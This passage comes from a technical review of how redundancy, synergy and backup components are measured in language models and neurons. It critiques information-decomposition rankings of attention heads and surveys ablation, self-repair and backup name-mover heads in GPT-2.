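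| Unrelated, and each switches with a 10% chance | 1.06 | 0 | 1.06 |

The heads in the last row are unrelated, yet they have the most synergy. This happens under both I_min, the definition in the study's methods section, and minimum mutual information, the definition that *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* attributes to the study. As in the COPY case, both definitions assign two unrelated units some redundant information about a joint target. The other parts must offset this, so some of the 16 become negative and persistent synergy becomes too large.

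A high synergy rank may therefore identify heads whose activity is steady and unlike that of other heads, whether or not the model combines their information. This would fit Bali and colleagues' finding that middle-layer heads are the least similar to other heads in their own layer.

Reducing each output to its norm discards its direction. The vectors (3, 4), (−3, −4) and (5, 0) all have a norm of 5, but adding them to the residual stream would have different effects. In the four constructed circuits, every unit is always +1 or −1, so its norm is always 1, and ΦID finds no information in any of them, not even the one bit of redundancy that ordinary PID finds. Even if the norms varied, two copies would have the same series of norms, and so the same score with every other head, whichever copy the output used. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification.

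Another problem is that the score measures how well the heads' norms predict those same norms one token later, and doesn't use the model's answer. Two heads whose norms both rise for several tokens at the end of each sentence would look redundant even if neither affected the answer.

Averaging over partners also hides pairs of heads that are redundant only with each other. Suppose one head in a 144-head model shares 0.53 bits of persistent redundancy with a single backup and none with the others. Its average over 143 partners is 0.004 bits. A head that shares 0.05 bits with every other head has an average more than 13 times as high. The ranking puts heads that slightly resemble many others higher, so it could easily miss a head with one perfect substitute.

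### Removing, disturbing and training the ranked heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads or experts cumulatively, from most to least synergistic, and compared the results with removal in five random orders. They measured damage as the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the intact and damaged models, averaged over the response. They gave both models the response generated by the intact one, so an early change in the damaged model's predictions could not alter its later input. In all four models, removing heads or experts in order of synergy changed the predictions more than removing them in random order.

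In a separate experiment that included the redundant heads, the researchers added random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads, the most redundant quarter or a random quarter. They then tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They added the noise to each chosen head's output weights and to the weights that produce its queries, which help determine where the head attends. For DeepSeek, they added it to all the parameters of the chosen experts. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic units and least with noise in the redundant ones.

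Zhang and colleagues came close to replicating this. They also recorded the norms of head outputs and used the same two parts of ΦID, which they call composition and preservation, but they subtracted the scores instead of the ranks. In Qwen3-8B, the most synergistic heads were again in the middle layers. When they removed heads cumulatively from Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell most for the synergistic heads, moderately for random heads and least for the redundant ones. The earlier study found the same order using noise instead of removal.

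The depth pattern is less stable. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the scores from the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons that follow the attention heads in each layer, synergy rose gradually with depth and was strongest in the later middle layers. They found the sharper peak only when they combined the MLPs with the heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues list omitting MLPs as a limitation, because MLPs hold many of a transformer's parameters and may store its factual knowledge.

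The synergy ranking also predicted which heads were most useful to train with reinforcement learning. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues updated only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, either the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five training runs for each. In supervised training, where the model learns from worked solutions, the choice made no significant difference. In reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH.

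They report the size of this advantage as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, with a correction for small samples. It was about 1.4 against the random half and 5.0 against the redundant half. With five runs per group, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 0 to 2.8 and 2.5 to 7.5. A small gain in accuracy gives a large g if the runs within each group barely differ, so these figures don't show how many more problems the models solved.

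If the spread was similar in all three groups, nearly three-quarters of the gap between synergistic and redundant training came from the redundant half doing worse than a random half. The result may therefore be stronger evidence that some heads are poor places to train than that synergistic heads are especially good ones. The researchers tried only fine-tuning and leave open whether the same choice of heads would help when training a model from scratch.

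### Synergy or depth?

The ranking depends strongly on depth, so the synergistic heads might matter more simply because they are in the middle layers. The random heads came from the whole model, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report matching them by layer.

Depth alone could produce the order they found. Suppose that disturbing any middle-layer head lowers accuracy by 2 points, disturbing any other head lowers it by 1, and a third of the heads are in the middle layers. If all the synergistic heads are in the middle layers and all the redundant heads are outside them, disturbing a synergistic head lowers accuracy by 2 points, a random head by 1.33 on average, and a redundant head by 1. Synergy would then appear to predict damage even though it makes no difference within any layer. Amjad and colleagues found a similar paradox in small networks.

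The researchers' best defence is that depth might be expected to have the opposite effect. Many pruning studies have found that middle layers are the easiest to remove, and Kim and Lim found that removing early layers was often catastrophic. If attention heads followed the same pattern, disturbing the redundant heads in the outer layers should have done the most damage.

But Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also argue that middle layers looked dispensable only because earlier studies used tasks that required little integration of information. If so, middle layers should be especially important for MATH, which makes the depth explanation plausible again. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for the premise. They gave a model sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern with different words. Classifiers trained to recognise the pattern in one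 vocabulary transferred best to the other when their input was what the middle layers had added. This evidence is about layers and doesn't show that the more synergistic heads within a layer contribute more to performance.

Ranking the heads within each layer would separate the two explanations. An experimenter could remove the most synergistic quarter of the heads in every layer, the most redundant quarter, or a random quarter, and compare the effects. Drawing random controls from the same layers as the original sets would work less well, because a synergistic set that includes nearly every head in a middle layer leaves too few others for comparison.

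Studies of other groupings of heads already use matched controls. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) grouped heads by how closely the directions one head writes to match those another reads from. Removing one of these groups destroyed 94.7% of a model's ability to copy text from earlier in its input. Wang follows the logic of an earlier study that compared such groups with matched random sets.

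### Why disturbing the redundant heads did little damage

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say that lesions to redundant parts should have little effect because "this is precisely the computational role of redundancy: providing robustness". That would follow if they had disturbed one redundant head at a time, but they disturbed a quarter of all the heads at once.

Heads that back up only each other should then have failed together, as the two units did in the constructed circuits with a parallel or dormant backup. If the redundant quarter contained many such pairs, and the models depended on what those pairs carried, disturbing the whole quarter should have impaired the models substantially.

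The backups could be outside the disturbed set, among the other three-quarters of the heads or in the MLPs. But when the researchers analyzed the network of pairwise scores, they found that redundancy was concentrated within groups of heads, whereas synergy was spread more widely. A redundant head's closest partners are therefore likely to be redundant too, and many would have been disturbed with it. This makes backups outside the set somewhat less likely for heads that duplicate one another.

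Removing the redundant heads may also have done little damage for reasons that don't involve backups. The heads may carry unused copies of information that other parts of the model deliver, or information that MATH problems don't require. Many heads are dispensable in any case. Kadem and Zheng cite an experiment that removed 70% to 90% of the heads in the language model BERT with minimal loss. In a translation model with 48 heads, only 17 caused a substantial drop in performance when removed one at a time. Little damage therefore doesn't by itself show why a particular group of heads was expendable.

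Noise also makes the result harder to interpret. A backup that compensates when a head's output is removed may not do so when that output is corrupted instead. Noise can also make unused units harmful, as Braun and colleagues found for neurons with zero outgoing weights. For a given amount of noise in its output weights, a head with a larger output adds a larger error to the residual stream. The redundant heads may have had small outputs. ΦID would not reveal this, because multiplying a head's norms by a constant does not change its information.

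### Standards for claims about synergy

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, a position paper from October 2026, uses the synergistic core as its main example from inside language models. It describes the core as causally necessary for abilities that require integration, and treats the ablations as causal evidence and the reinforcement learning result as evidence of control. Fernando Rosas is an author of both papers.

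Its own, stricter guidelines distinguish synergy in recordings from synergy under intervention, and recommend randomising the supposed cause. In the ablation experiments, the researchers chose heads by their synergy but did not change it. The heads also differed in depth, and perhaps in output size, so the experiments show that those heads matter but not that synergy is the reason.

The guidelines also recommend a second target, a second time lag and a second definition of redundancy that could give different results from the first. The synergistic-core study follows one recommendation, to try more than one kind of unit, by covering both attention heads and experts. But its target is always the norms of the same pair of units one token later.

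The guidelines also recommend comparing the score with a *null model*, which is data with any relation between the units removed. For a series of norms, a researcher can cut each head's series into blocks and shuffle the blocks, which largely preserves each head's steadiness but removes its relation to other heads. The unrelated heads in the earlier table would keep nearly all of their 1.06 bits of persistent synergy after shuffling, which would show that the score does not come from interaction between them. The guidelines also recommend testing software on known cases, including one with only unique information, where minimum mutual information and the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues give different results.

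The position paper also predicts that models will do worse on questions that require combining separate facts, even when people find those questions no harder. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where the distance is walkable but the car has to be there. The paper predicts that the middle layers will matter most for such questions. Testing this would help show what the middle layers do, but connecting the effect to synergy would still require a comparison within layers.

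### Heads that do little are not the same as heads with backups

In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) test a head's effect separately from its information. They study models that answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that aren't there.

The causal test replaces one head's output with noise that has the same mean and covariance, and measures how much the direction of the layer's output changes. A head is causally redundant if its effect is more than three standard deviations below the average for its layer. The informational test masks the image, the text or both. A head is informationally redundant if masking both hardly changes its output compared with other heads. The causal test comes first because a head can contain rich information and still have almost no effect, as is true of an unused copy.

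Neither test shows whether another head could replace the one being tested. The informational test uses the image and the text as its sources of information, so it doesn't measure whether two heads carry the same information. The causal test changes one head and measures the result at the end of the same layer, before any later layer can compensate. A head with a large output would therefore appear essential even if the next layer contained a perfect backup, and a head with a tiny output would appear redundant even if nothing could replace it.

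The causal test may also exclude very few heads. Qin and colleagues report that the effects are close to normally distributed. In a normal distribution, about 0.13% of values fall more than three standard deviations below the average, which would be one or two heads in a model with 1,024 heads.

Their results conflict on whether excluding those heads helps. The exclusion affects only which heads they go on to adjust and removes nothing from the model. With it, LLaVA-1.5-7B has an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 87.84 on a test of whether objects are present in images. One table gives 86.89 without the causal test. Another gives 87.89 with the threshold set infinitely low, which should be the same condition because no head can be excluded. The two figures differ by a single digit, so one may be a misprint. The higher one is more plausible because the causal test excludes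 so few heads.

The study's main finding concerns "synergy heads", which use both image and text without depending strongly on either. The image's share in these heads was 0.28 when the model described something that wasn't in the image, compared with 0.43 for correct words. Increasing the image's share in LLaVA-1.5-7B reduced the proportion of captions with invented objects from 51.0% to 36.9%. This intervention provides evidence about the balance between image and text, but not about the synergistic core, whose heads are classified by how pairs of heads vary over time.

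### A redundancy score at its ceiling

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) measured shared information between heads more directly. For each of 500 mathematics problems, Bouchaffra recorded which token each head attended to most at every position, and treated the sequence of these tokens as the head's state. The mutual information between two heads' states measures how much they share. For three heads, Bouchaffra used a form of co-information in which negative values mean redundancy. Every group of three heads in the tested layers of BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama had a negative value.

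The number of samples could have produced this result. In the first layer of BERT, almost every pair of heads shares 6.215 nats of information, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest estimate possible with 500 samples. Each head in such a pair had a different sequence for every problem, so knowing one head's sequence was enough to identify the problem and thus the other head's sequence. Shuffling one head's 500 sequences would destroy any real relation between the two heads, but the estimate would still be 6.215.

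The ceiling also explains the scores for groups of three heads. If three heads each have a different sequence for every problem, their score is −6.215, whatever they compute. In GPT-2, heads 0, 1 and 2 score −5.403. Head 1 has a lower entropy than the others, and the least informative pairs in that layer share about 5.4. If heads 0 and 2 are at the ceiling, the three heads' score is exactly minus the entropy of head 1.

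Bouchaffra then scored each head in GPT-2 by its entropy plus half the information it shared with the other heads in its layer. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in each layer raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38.0. At pruning rates of 12% or less, random removal sometimes did better.

Bouchaffra's method mostly removes heads whose attention varies least from one problem to the next. Near the ceiling, the information a head shares with each of the others almost equals its own entropy, so in a layer of 12 heads its score is about 1 + 11/2 = 6.5 times its entropy. The result may therefore not contradict the synergistic-core study, even though the heads it found dispensable shared the least information with others. The experiment removes the same share of heads from every layer, which is worth copying, but it doesn't test whether heads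 that share information can replace one another.

### Single and joint ablation of redundant pairs

Nobody appears to have chosen pairs of heads for their high persistent redundancy and then compared removing each head alone with removing both. The nearest data come from the particle-physics network in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. The pair with the lowest interaction effect, −1.512, also had highly similar outputs. Another pair within a single layer was almost as low, at −1.498. Pairs with one head from each of the two layers were roughly independent. In that network, high similarity went with the opposite of the interaction expected between heads that back each other up.

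Testing every pair within a layer would be practical in GPT-2 small. Each of its 12 layers has 12 heads, which makes 66 pairs per layer and 792 in total, or 936 runs with the 144 single ablations. Each highly redundant pair would need a control pair from the same layer, with low redundancy but similar output sizes and similar damage when each head is removed alone. The experimenter should measure damage as the fall in the correct answer's lead, because accuracy and KL divergence can make independent heads appear to interact. The runs should be repeated with at least two kinds of replacement value.

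| What the two redundant heads are | Damage from removing one | Damage from removing both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups for each other | small | large | positive |
| A working head and its unused copy | large for one head only | the same | near zero |
| Heads the task does not need | small | small | near zero |
| Heads with a shared backup elsewhere | small | small | near zero |
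| Heads with opposed effects | large for at least one | smaller than the sum | negative |

If persistently redundant heads are backups, the interaction effect should be more positive in the redundant pairs than in their controls. If they are unused or unimportant, the effects should be near zero in both groups.

Pairs of heads within a layer cannot include every kind of backup. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so removing one cannot change the other's activity on a given text. A later layer may still switch from one to the other, as the last step does in the circuit with a dormant backup. But a head that changes its own activity to compensate for a removed head must be in a later layer than the removed one. Finding those backups requires testing pairs from different layers, with control pairs from the same two layers.

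GPT-2 small has backup heads, which can be used to check the method. Gong and colleagues mapped the pairwise interactions among the heads that complete a sentence with a name, and found a block of strong interactions among the main name heads and their known backups. A redundancy score that detects backups should be high for those pairs. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports separate synergy and redundancy values, based on interventions, for all 45 pairs among ten GPT-2 heads on the same task. One combination of head types has an average synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of 0.003. Calculating persistent synergy and redundancy for the same 45 pairs would show whether the values from recordings agree with those from interventions.

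The table shows the same pattern of damage for heads the task doesn't need and heads that share a backup elsewhere in the model. Telling them apart requires removing larger groups. The groups of redundant heads that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found are natural candidates, and the damage from removing them could be compared with the damage from removing the same number of other heads from the same layers.

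## Language models: components that take over after damage

The best-documented backups in a language model were found through ablation, not through a measure of redundancy. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with a name. To check that they had not missed any copies, they removed all three heads that write the name to the output, and were surprised that the model hardly did worse.

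### The name circuit and its backups

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

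Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads, which carry out the rule in three main steps. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others pass on the repeated name's position, which steers later heads away from it. *Name movers* then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

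Wang and colleagues removed the name movers by replacing these heads' outputs with averages taken from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. The lead fell by only 5%. When they measured every head's contribution again, some heads that had added little were now the main contributors. They selected eight of these as *backup name movers*, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

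Gong and colleagues later found that removing the name movers raises the combined contribution of the eight heads from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. The eight heads already contribute something in the intact model, so as a group they are partly a parallel backup and partly a dormant one.

To test whether the rise matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while freezing the eight backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. The lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by only 0.27 on average, but that figure varied by 0.37, so the contrast is weaker than it looks from the averages. Freezing the eight heads that their own method selected lowered it by 0.90.

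### Direct effects and total effects

Researchers can also detect compensation without knowing which unit provides it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of a unit's importance. The *direct effect* is what the unit's own output adds to the answer's score while every other unit stays fixed. The *total effect* is the change in that score when the unit is ablated and all later units recalculate. In a transformer, every component adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can estimate the direct effect by applying the model's final step to that output alone.

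McGrath and colleagues gave a model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that required factual recall, such as which sport a named person plays. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

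Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the comparison into a formula:

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the ablated unit's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 logits and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3 logits.

Comparing a unit's direct effect with its total effect distinguishes some cases that single ablation alone cannot. A working unit with a backup has a large direct effect and a small total effect, whereas an unused copy has no effect of either kind. But the comparison identifies only the unit that has a backup, not the backup itself, so a fully dormant backup still looks like an unused copy.

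Rushing and Nanda also tested how general self-repair is by ablating single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for many of their models. Earlier studies had used narrow tasks or removed whole layers. Many heads in later layers were partly repaired in several model families, but none was repaired perfectly across all the text. Repair of the same head also varied greatly between tokens, with later components sometimes restoring almost nothing and sometimes restoring more than the head had contributed. An average repair of 70% can therefore include many inputs on which later components restore almost nothing.

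It is also unclear why training produces self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was the cause. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, but it could still strengthen the effect in GPT-2. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of head 9.9 grew with further training on the name task, and suggests dropout as one possible reason. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that tolerate the loss.

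### Rescaling after an ablation

A rise in other units' contributions can occur even if no unit takes over. One cause is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If the divisor changes from S to S′, Rushing and Nanda show that

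change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original score is 15 logits, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 logits. The 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss, although no other unit has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head contributes most. They treat this as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap extreme percentages. Rescaling also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of such tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

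Rescaling explains much less of what happens in the name circuit. When Gong and colleagues kept the divisors fixed, the known backups retained about 80% of the growth in their effects. The growth in other heads largely disappeared, which made the backups easier to find.

### Suppression that stops

Some units lower the answer's logit in the intact model and stop doing so after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda describe a unit that adds 1 to an answer's logit and a later unit that subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first unit also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The table compares this suppressor with a hypothetical dormant backup that adds 0.7 once the main unit is removed.

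| | Suppressor | Dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the second unit, intact | −0.7 | 0 |
| Contribution of the second unit without the main unit | 0 | +0.7 |
| Damage from removing the main unit | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Self-repair | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Interaction effect | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Further damage from freezing the second unit | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Further damage from removing the second unit | 0 | 0.7 |

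Self-repair, the interaction effect and freezing give the same result for a backup unit as for a suppressor. Freezing fails to distinguish them because it holds the suppressor at −0.7, which does as much harm as holding the backup at zero. Removing the second unit after the main one has been removed does distinguish them, because only the backup is then doing anything useful.

The eight heads in GPT-2 small pass this test as a group. When Gong and colleagues removed them along with the name movers, the drop was about 1 logit larger than when they removed the name movers alone.

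But suppression also weakens in the same circuit. Wang and colleagues found that the two heads that oppose the answer did so less after the name movers were removed, and 10.7 even began to support it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each process contributes in larger models on the same task. Their accounting rule is

D = H + R + B + N,

where D is the direct contribution of the removed heads and H is the resulting fall in the right name's lead. The other three terms are repair: R comes from weaker suppression, B from the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N from rescaling.

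In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads that retrieve the name triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Other components supplied 0.51 of this and weaker suppression accounted for 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. The 0.51 may not all be backup, because a component that Gupta and colleagues did not classify as a suppressor may still have opposed the answer. A change from −0.3 to −0.1 adds as much to B as a change from 0 to 0.2.

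The balance changes with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order. The table shows results for the smallest and the largest. The first four rows describe the intact model or the removal of heads that contribute 0.5 logits, and the last row comes from a similar test at about 0.8 logits.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact model (logits) | 1.1 | 0.2 |
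| Contribution removed (logits) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in the right name's lead (logits) | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| Share of the loss left after suppression weakens | 27% | almost 90% |
| Share of what is left that other heads offset | 80% | 9% |

The small model did slightly better after the damage, while the large one lost three-quarters of what the heads had contributed. Much of the small model's resilience came from suppression that was no longer needed, but its other heads also compensated more. The trend was similar in OPT, another family of models. These results don't show that large models have little self-repair in general. McGrath and colleagues found 70% restoration in a model with 7 billion parameters, although they removed whole layers and tested factual recall.

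### Is all self-repair released suppression?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is always the release of an opposition that was already there. Instead of deleting a unit, they vary the strength λ of the signal it carries. At λ = 1 the unit has its natural activity, at λ = 0 it favours neither answer, and at λ = −1 it has the activity it would have if the opposite answer were right. They then measure the effect E of a later unit and fit a line:

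E = own + γλ.

A negative γ means that the later unit supports the answer more as the signal weakens. Such a unit is called a *counterweight*. In four language models that judged whether statements were true, 68 of 81 candidate units had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

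The straight line is evidence against a switch that turns on only when a signal disappears, like the dormant backup in circuit C. But a negative slope doesn't show that a unit is a suppressor. If the two imaginary units in the earlier table respond in proportion to the signal, the suppressor contributes −0.7λ and the backup contributes 0.7 − 0.7λ. Both have a slope of −0.7, but they differ in "own", which is what the unit contributes once the signal is gone.

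In each of the four models, the neuron that Ahmad and colleagues highlight has a negative "own" value for both true and false statements. These neurons still oppose the right answer when the signal is neutralised, and begin to support it only when the signal is reversed strongly enough towards the wrong answer. In the name circuit, the joint removals by Gong and colleagues show that the backups provide real support. Ahmad and colleagues are probably right that the capacity to respond exists before any ablation, but that is also true of a backup.

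Opposition between neighbouring layers could produce self-repair on a much larger scale. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they strengthened or weakened one layer's output, the next layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion. Removing a layer in these models therefore also removes the next layer's correction of it. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this mechanism doesn't explain its backup heads.

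### Activity that never occurs naturally

Rushing and Nanda also warn that later units may respond to the unnatural activity an ablation creates in ways unrelated to their normal function. They first assumed that models repaired themselves by design, but became more cautious after the discovery of rescaling.

Ahmad and colleagues calculated how often this happens when an experimenter replaces a name mover's activity with its average. For each pair of sentences with the two names swapped, they checked whether the average lay between the head's values on the two sentences. It fell outside that range for 8% of pairs with head 9.9 and 40% with head 9.6. The same replacement can therefore be a much more extreme change for one head than for another.

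Two results suggest that the backups in GPT-2 small are not just a reaction to strange activity, and that they respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. The heads that Ahmad and colleagues tested also responded when the name movers' activity stayed within its natural range. Gong and colleagues repeated their search after removing 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to match the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they shifted the model's predictions. The search ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time with the real name movers removed, but only 40% of the time with the matched sets removed. Guessing would give 50%.

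### What the undamaged model shows

The same measure can be used to compare how well other methods would have identified the backups before the damage. In the intact model, single ablation, which removes one head at a time, ranked a backup above another head 60% of the time. The best of the methods that estimate each head's importance from the intact model did so 67% of the time. *Co-activation*, a form of similarity that looks for heads that are active together, did so 93% of the time.

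Co-activation narrowed the search for the backup heads but was less good at picking them out from the top of the list. The eight backups are compared with 133 other heads, so a score of 93% means that about nine of those others outrank the average backup. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with the eight heads that scored highest for co-activation, and compared the lead with its value after removing the name movers and the known backups. The difference was 1.79 logits, larger than the 0.99 for their own method and the 1.24 for random heads.

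Wang and colleagues examined what the eight backups do before any damage. Four attend to the right name and copy it, much as the name movers do. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the wrong name, and one attends to the repeated name and lowers its score. Six of the eight are in layers 10 and 11, where Ahmad and colleagues could measure how these heads respond to a weaker signal from heads 9.6 and 9.9.

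| Backup head | Behaviour in the intact model | Rise in effect when the signal is neutralised (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | like a name mover | 0.004 |
| 10.6 | like a name mover | 0.012 |
| 10.10 | like a name mover | 0.018 |
| 11.9 | copies both names | 0.018 |
| 10.2 | copies both names | 0.084 |
| 11.2 | favours the wrong name | 0.127 |

The heads that most resemble name movers respond least, and the responses of 10.1 and 10.6 are too small to distinguish from zero. If this held more widely, choosing backups by their resemblance to the working unit would favour the wrong candidates. But this is a sample of only six heads, and the third name mover, 10.0, remained in place, so the heads that resemble name movers might respond only when it fails too. These responses are also small compared with that of the suppressing head 10.7, whose effect rises by 0.886.

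Whether the backups share information with the name movers depends on which sentences the experimenter uses. Wang and colleagues drew their names from a list of 100. If all 100 names are equally likely, an ideal name mover, which writes only the right name, carries 6.64 bits about the answer. An ideal head that writes both names in the sentence equally narrows the answer to two names, so it carries 5.64 bits. Minimum mutual information would count 5.64 bits as redundant. If every sentence is about Mary and John, the name mover carries 1 bit about which of them is the answer, the other head carries none, and their redundancy is zero. Neither value shows whether the second head would start choosing the right name after the name mover failed.

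On more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation, so "backup" may describe what they do on the name-completion task rather than a special kind of head. They also began moving names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. To explain why some backups resemble the heads they replace, Rushing and Nanda suggest that an earlier head may perform a function and remove the signal that it is still needed, while a later head performs it only if that signal remains. If so, recordings from varied text might show that the heads share a function even when recordings from name-completion prompts do not.

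This explanation may not extend to every kind of head. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that *induction heads*, which help a model repeat earlier text, are not repaired. Gong and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. In eight models other than GPT-2, they added either induction heads selected by their method or random heads to the known circuit. The circuit responded to damage more like the whole model with the selected heads than with the random ones. Across four kinds of heads in the name and repetition tasks, the method's scores agreed with the repair that each head provided in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Although the method removes the main heads first, it predicts poorly how much each remaining head will compensate.

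## Information measures that include intervention

Several measures are meant to combine the strengths of mutual information and ablation by counting only information that reaches the output. One uses only recordings, while the others require the experimenter to set units to chosen values.

### Information that reaches the choice

A neuroscientist who records an animal's brain during a task knows the stimulus S, the neural response R and the animal's choice C on every trial. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*, define *intersection information* as the part of the response's information about the stimulus that also informs the choice. They build it from partial information decomposition (PID):

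intersection information = min[Red_C(S, R), Red_S(R, C)],

where Red_C(S, R) is the redundancy of the stimulus and the response about the choice, and Red_S(R, C) is the redundancy of the response and the choice about the stimulus.

The first term alone is not enough, because it can be positive even when the response carries no information about the stimulus. This happens, for example, when the stimulus and response are independent coin flips and the choice is their AND. The second term can't exceed the information between response and stimulus, which is zero here, so the intersection information is also zero.

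In the four constructed circuits, the message M is the stimulus and the output is the choice. M, both units and the output always have the same value, so every unit in every circuit, including the unused copy, has 1 bit of intersection information.

Adding noise separates the circuits only a little. If each unit copies M wrongly one time in ten, independently of the other, both units in circuit A (the parallel backup) have 0.53 bits. In B, C and D, u₁ has 0.53 bits and u₂ has 0.32. In B, u₂ has no influence on the output, and it has 0.32 bits only because it and the output both follow M. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a response that passes information on from one that merely correlates with whatever does.

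The measure also depends on the animal making mistakes. If the animal always chooses correctly, the choice equals the stimulus, and the intersection information equals the information the neural response carries about the stimulus. Pica and colleagues analysed 299 neurons in rats that were telling textures apart by touch, which they did correctly 76.9% of the time. The timing of a neuron's spikes and its firing rate carried similar amounts of information about the texture, but about 80% of the information in timing was also related to the choice, compared with 30% for rate. A network that classifies its training images almost perfectly makes too few errors on them for such a comparison.

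A single unit can have zero intersection information and still contribute to performance. Suppose one unit carries a random bit, another carries the message XOR that bit, and the output recombines them to recover the message. Neither unit alone has any information about the message, so each has zero intersection information, yet losing either one reduces accuracy to chance. Pica and colleagues' statement that a response with zero intersection information cannot contribute to performance is therefore too strong for single units. The measure gives the correct value, 1 bit, only when applied to the two units as a single response.

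### Redundancy in correct and incorrect choices

*Behavioural relevance of redundant and synergistic stimulus information between functionally connected neurons* uses intersection information to choose which neurons to study. Mice had to lick a spout after a low tone and hold still after a high one. The researchers selected 20 auditory cortex neurons with significant intersection information from each of 12 recording sessions. They called two neurons linked if one's past activity improved predictions of the other's activity. They then decomposed the information each pair carried about the tone.

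Redundancy in linked pairs was ten times as high when the mice chose correctly as when they chose wrongly, while synergy was less than twice as high. The researchers conclude that redundancy is highly beneficial for correct judgements, possibly because it helps information spread to other neurons.

Circuit A produces the same pattern without any such benefit. The table compares the mice with a version of A in which each unit is independently wrong one time in ten. All values are in bits.

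| | Redundancy, correct | Redundancy, incorrect | Synergy, correct | Synergy, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked pairs in mice | 0.121 | 0.012 | 0.093 | 0.053 |
| Circuit A with noisy copies | 0.714 | 0.007 | 0.186 | 0.093 |

This circuit is right 90% of the time, the same as a single noisy copy, so the second unit doesn't improve accuracy. Redundancy drops sharply on incorrect trials because the circuit errs mostly when its two units disagree, so separating trials by outcome also tends to separate them by agreement.

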